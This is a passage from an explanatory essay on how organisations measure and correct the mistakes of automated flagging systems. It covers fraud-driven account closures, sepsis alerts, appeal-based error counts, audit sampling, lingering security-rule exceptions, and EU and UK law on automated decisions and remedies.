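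Researchers call this problem selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which cases have outcomes that can be observed. A lender loses money when borrowers default, so it sees those mistakes, but it doesn't see which rejected applicants would have repaid, even though they were harmed by the rejection. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial. Nobody can then observe whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime if released.

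Selective labels can also hide missed cases. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that child-welfare agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in the cases they choose to investigate. A company that closes accounts has both problems, because a closed account makes no more payments that could show it was legitimate, and nobody checks the accounts that the detector did not flag.

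A randomised comparison can recover part of what is missing, as D'Amour explains using a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose the company in the running example randomly divides its 1,000,000 accounts between two review procedures, so that each half contains about 500 bad accounts. Victims' complaints eventually expose the bad accounts that stay open.

| Procedure | Accounts closed | Bad accounts left open |
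|---|---|---|
| Current | 5,445 | 50 |
| New | 1,000 | 80 |

The new procedure closes 4,445 fewer accounts and leaves 30 more bad ones open. So 30 of the closures it avoids would have been correct and 4,415 would have been wrongful. The company learns this without knowing whether any particular closed account was good or bad. The method doesn't measure how many wrongful closures remain under the new procedure, and it fails if fraudsters expelled from one half open new accounts in the other.

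### Counting errors by appeals

Many organisations count a mistake only when someone appeals and wins. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of those customers, 100 appeal, and the company reopens 60 accounts. If it counts only these reversals as errors, it reports an error rate of 0.6%, when the true rate is 10%.

Counting successful appeals finds only 6% of the mistakes, because only one in ten wronged customers appeals and 60% of those appeals succeed. It also means treating the 40 rejected appeals as proof that the company was right. If the company makes its appeal form harder to find and only 50 people use it, about 30 will win and the reported error rate will fall to 0.3%. Meta's low error rate for removing suspected child abuse material comes from this kind of count.

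### Actions that confirm themselves

In hospitals, an alert can change the records that researchers later use to judge it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient also showed signs of organ failure. Suppose 13 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis and another 20 have organ trouble from another cause. If the alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten of those 20, the records will show 23 cases of sepsis. The measured PPV rises from 13% to 23%, although the alerts are no better than before. Patients with sepsis whom nobody treats aren't counted as having it, so some of the model's misses go unrecorded too.

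Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They think the effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model launched and the hospitals had already been using alerts from an older one. These facts make a large change at launch unlikely, but the older model's alerts could have inflated the earlier rates in the same way.

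Successful treatment can make a correct alert look like a false positive. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within the next six hours. If doctors respond to an alert with fluids and hydrocortisone, they may prevent the fall that the model correctly predicted.

According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can keep its measured accuracy after launch while its use harms patients, and a drop in accuracy can be a sign that it helps them. The same problem could arise when a bank freezes the account of a customer it expects to default on a loan. If the freeze blocks the customer's wages, the customer may miss a payment, and the bank will count its prediction as correct.

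### What to measure

A silent trial avoids these distortions. The detector runs on real cases, but staff don't see its alerts, and someone later checks which were right. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently at the same time, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial is much easier to run before launch.

A silent trial measures only the detector. D'Amour notes that researchers can run an AI system on old cases, but they can't find out how the people who decided those cases would have decided them with the system's advice. Once staff begin to act on the alerts, the company has to measure the PPV again at each action. The table shows the PPV at each action for the running example, with two clerks who review carefully and independently.

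| Action | Correct actions | Wrongful actions | PPV | Wrongful actions per 100,000 accounts checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment after every alert | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 999 |
| Freeze the account after one clerk confirms | 810 | about 500 | 62% | 50 |
| Close the account after both clerks confirm | 729 | about 25 | 97% | 2.5 |

The last column is necessary because the PPV can improve without any benefit to honest customers. If a wave of fraud increases the number of bad accounts tenfold, the PPV of the alerts rises from 8.3% to 47.6%, but the company still holds the payments of about 990 honest customers per 100,000 accounts. A company that checks accounts every month should also count how many different people it wrongs in a year.

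The average time to reversal leaves out everyone whose case has not been reversed. If the 60 successful appeals took five days each, the company can report an average of five days, even though 940 customers never got their accounts back. A better measure is the share of all wrongful closures that the company reverses within a week or a month.

The company should also calculate these figures for different groups of customers. A false-positive rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for nine-tenths of the good customers and 5.5% for the other tenth, who would account for 55% of the false alerts. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. But they compared AUCs, and two groups with the same AUC can have different false-positive rates at the threshold a hospital uses.

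Automatic measurements also miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that established high-risk industries routinely record near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. One near miss to record would be a gun alert that a reviewer cancels just before a principal calls the police.

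### How many cases to audit

To find out how many of its closures are wrongful, the company doesn't have to wait for appeals. It can pick closed accounts at random and investigate them thoroughly. The number it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected share of wrongful closures, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If the company expects 10% and wants a margin of three percentage points, it needs to audit 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.0009, or about 385 accounts. An audit of that size would find about 38 wrongful closures. The company would then know that it had probably closed between 700 and 1,300 of the 10,000 accounts wrongly, whereas appeals had revealed 60. At twenty minutes per account, the audit takes about 130 hours. To get an equally precise result for each of five groups of customers, the company would need to audit about 385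 closures from each group.

Like any second reviewer, the auditors need evidence that the first ones didn't have, or they will report many wrongful closures as correct.

Finding missed cases takes a much larger sample, because they are rare among unflagged accounts. In the running example, 100 of the 989,110 unflagged accounts are bad. The company would have to check about 29,600 of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take nearly 2,500 hours at five minutes each. It can save time by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. If half of the missed accounts are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones, about 600 checks there would give the same chance. It should still check some low-scoring accounts, since the detector may give a new kind of fraud a very low score.

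### Silenced alarms

An organisation that discovers many false alerts will want to silence them, and this can hide missed cases for years. Dhananjeyan and U found more than five exceptions added to security rules for every one removed. They estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. When maintainers do remove an exception, they do so within the first year 76% of the time.

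Their proposed explanation is that people review a rule when it produces an alert. An exception stops the alert, so nobody has a reason to reconsider it. The data fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. If maintainers reviewed exceptions by importance, they would pay most attention to exceptions to the collection's only rule for an attack method. But 63 of 71 such exceptions (89%) were still in force, about the same share as for rules with a backup (86%).

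One rule detects programs that load a Windows component used for backup copies, which ransomware often tampers with just before encrypting a victim's files. In October 2022, a maintainer added an exception for everything in the "Program Files" folder and left a note asking users to replace it with the specific programs they use. The general exception was still there three and a half years later. An attacker needs special access to put a program in that folder, but 64.1% of the file names and folders listed in the exceptions would let through an attacker who had no special access and just chose the right file name.

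The study covers a public collection of rules, not any organisation's live system, and it didn't look for attacks that used these gaps. Only one person labelled the sample used to test the counting method. Still, thieves could easily exploit similar gaps in account monitoring. Suppose the company exempts customers who receive irregular lump sums, because they cause many of its false alerts. Thieves who learn of the exemption can make their deposits look similar and avoid triggering an alert.

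Dhananjeyan and U suggest giving each exception an expiry or review date, and starting with the 12.3% of file and folder exceptions that are both broad and easy to exploit. The company could also let the detector keep recording silenced alerts without sending them to anyone, and audit a sample each month to see if real fraud has begun to appear among them.

### What the law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rule covers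 account freezes made by a bank's software without human involvement, but not mistaken freezes made by clerks who actually review each alert.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, the SCHUFA judgment) extended this rule to companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. If the court had ruled otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, and the lender couldn't have explained it.

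This ruling makes the supplier of a flag responsible at the hand-off, where both the uncertainty and the reasons were lost in earlier cases. But it rests on a finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, so its reach depends on how recipients behave. A clerk who confirms 90% of a vendor's alerts seems to draw strongly on them, while the careful clerk in the running example confirms only 12%. The careful clerk's 500 mistakes probably fall outside the rule, even though those customers also lose access to their money.

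Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that reviewers can understand the systems' limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Before anyone acts on a remote face-recognition match, two competent people must each confirm it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes many police tools and decisions about public benefits but not financial fraud detection, so the oversight duty doesn't cover most bank account freezes. Wernick and colleagues also call the Act's accuracy requirements vague.

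The oversight duty doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, within two to 15 days. The definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, Sidhu and colleagues note, so a false alert that someone stops in time wouldn't count.

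Britain has loosened its version of the GDPR rule. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Further rules on how organisations handle data-protection complaints apply from 19 June 2026, according to a business guide also titled *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

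The British law treats a decision as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The law could therefore cover decisions in which a clerk merely approves what the software proposes. HMRC's staff, for instance, suspended child benefit by hand, but in the first rollout they had little evidence except the travel match. The affected families can't use the new rules, which apply only from 5 February 2026.

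The safeguards also don't have to come before the action. A bank could freeze an account first and let the customer respond afterwards, unless ministers use their power to set rules on timing. The police can withhold the safeguards if they would harm an investigation, as long as a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. Someone wrongly flagged might then never find out, and would have to rely on that reconsideration to correct the mistake.

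### What a remedy needs

A wronged customer has to learn of the action, know enough to contest it, and reach a reviewer who can reverse it. The correction then has to reach everyone who received the flag. Fewer customers remain after each step. Suppose 90% of the 1,000 customers whose accounts were wrongly closed learn what happened, half of those understand the reason well enough to appeal, and a reviewer reopens 80% of their accounts. If the company then corrects every copy of the flag for only 35% of these customers, as in the earlier example of ten firms, 126 of the original 1,000 are fully cleared.

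A perfect reviewer would raise that number only to about 158, but reliably correcting the copies would raise it to 360. A company that spends its whole budget on better appeal staff may therefore help few people.

People should be notified before the action whenever a delay does little harm, as now happens with child benefit. The notice should also reach them through a channel they can still use after the action, unlike the email account and phone line that the San Francisco father lost.

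Reasons have to name a fact the person can dispute, such as the missing record of Simon Pilbrow's return from Vienna, which he could answer with proof of his flight home. If a company writes "We couldn't confirm the source of the £6,000 deposit on 3 May", an honest customer knows which receipt to send, and the message reveals little about how the detector works. Companies worry that more detailed reasons will teach criminals how to avoid detection, and SCHUFA wanted to protect its formula, but a customer rarely needs the formula.

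The reviewer needs new evidence, time to read it and the power to reverse the action. The head of Michigan's collections unit lacked that power. During the review, the company can restore whatever carries little risk, such as incoming wages and rent payments.

When the company reverses one case, it should also look for others like it. If an appeal shows that a rule wrongly flags a certain kind of deposit, the company can search its records for every account it closed under that rule. Only this search helps the 900 customers who never appealed. Michigan did something similar when it reviewed its fraud findings, mostly without waiting for each person to complain.

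To correct every copy of a mistaken flag, the company needs a record of everyone who received it and confirmation from each that they have removed it, including from private notes. Some recipients won't reply, so a shared flag should expire after, say, 90 days unless the original company renews it with current evidence. Renewals take work, and a real fraudster will occasionally benefit from a missed one, but a forgotten copy of a mistaken flag would stop harming an honest customer within three months.
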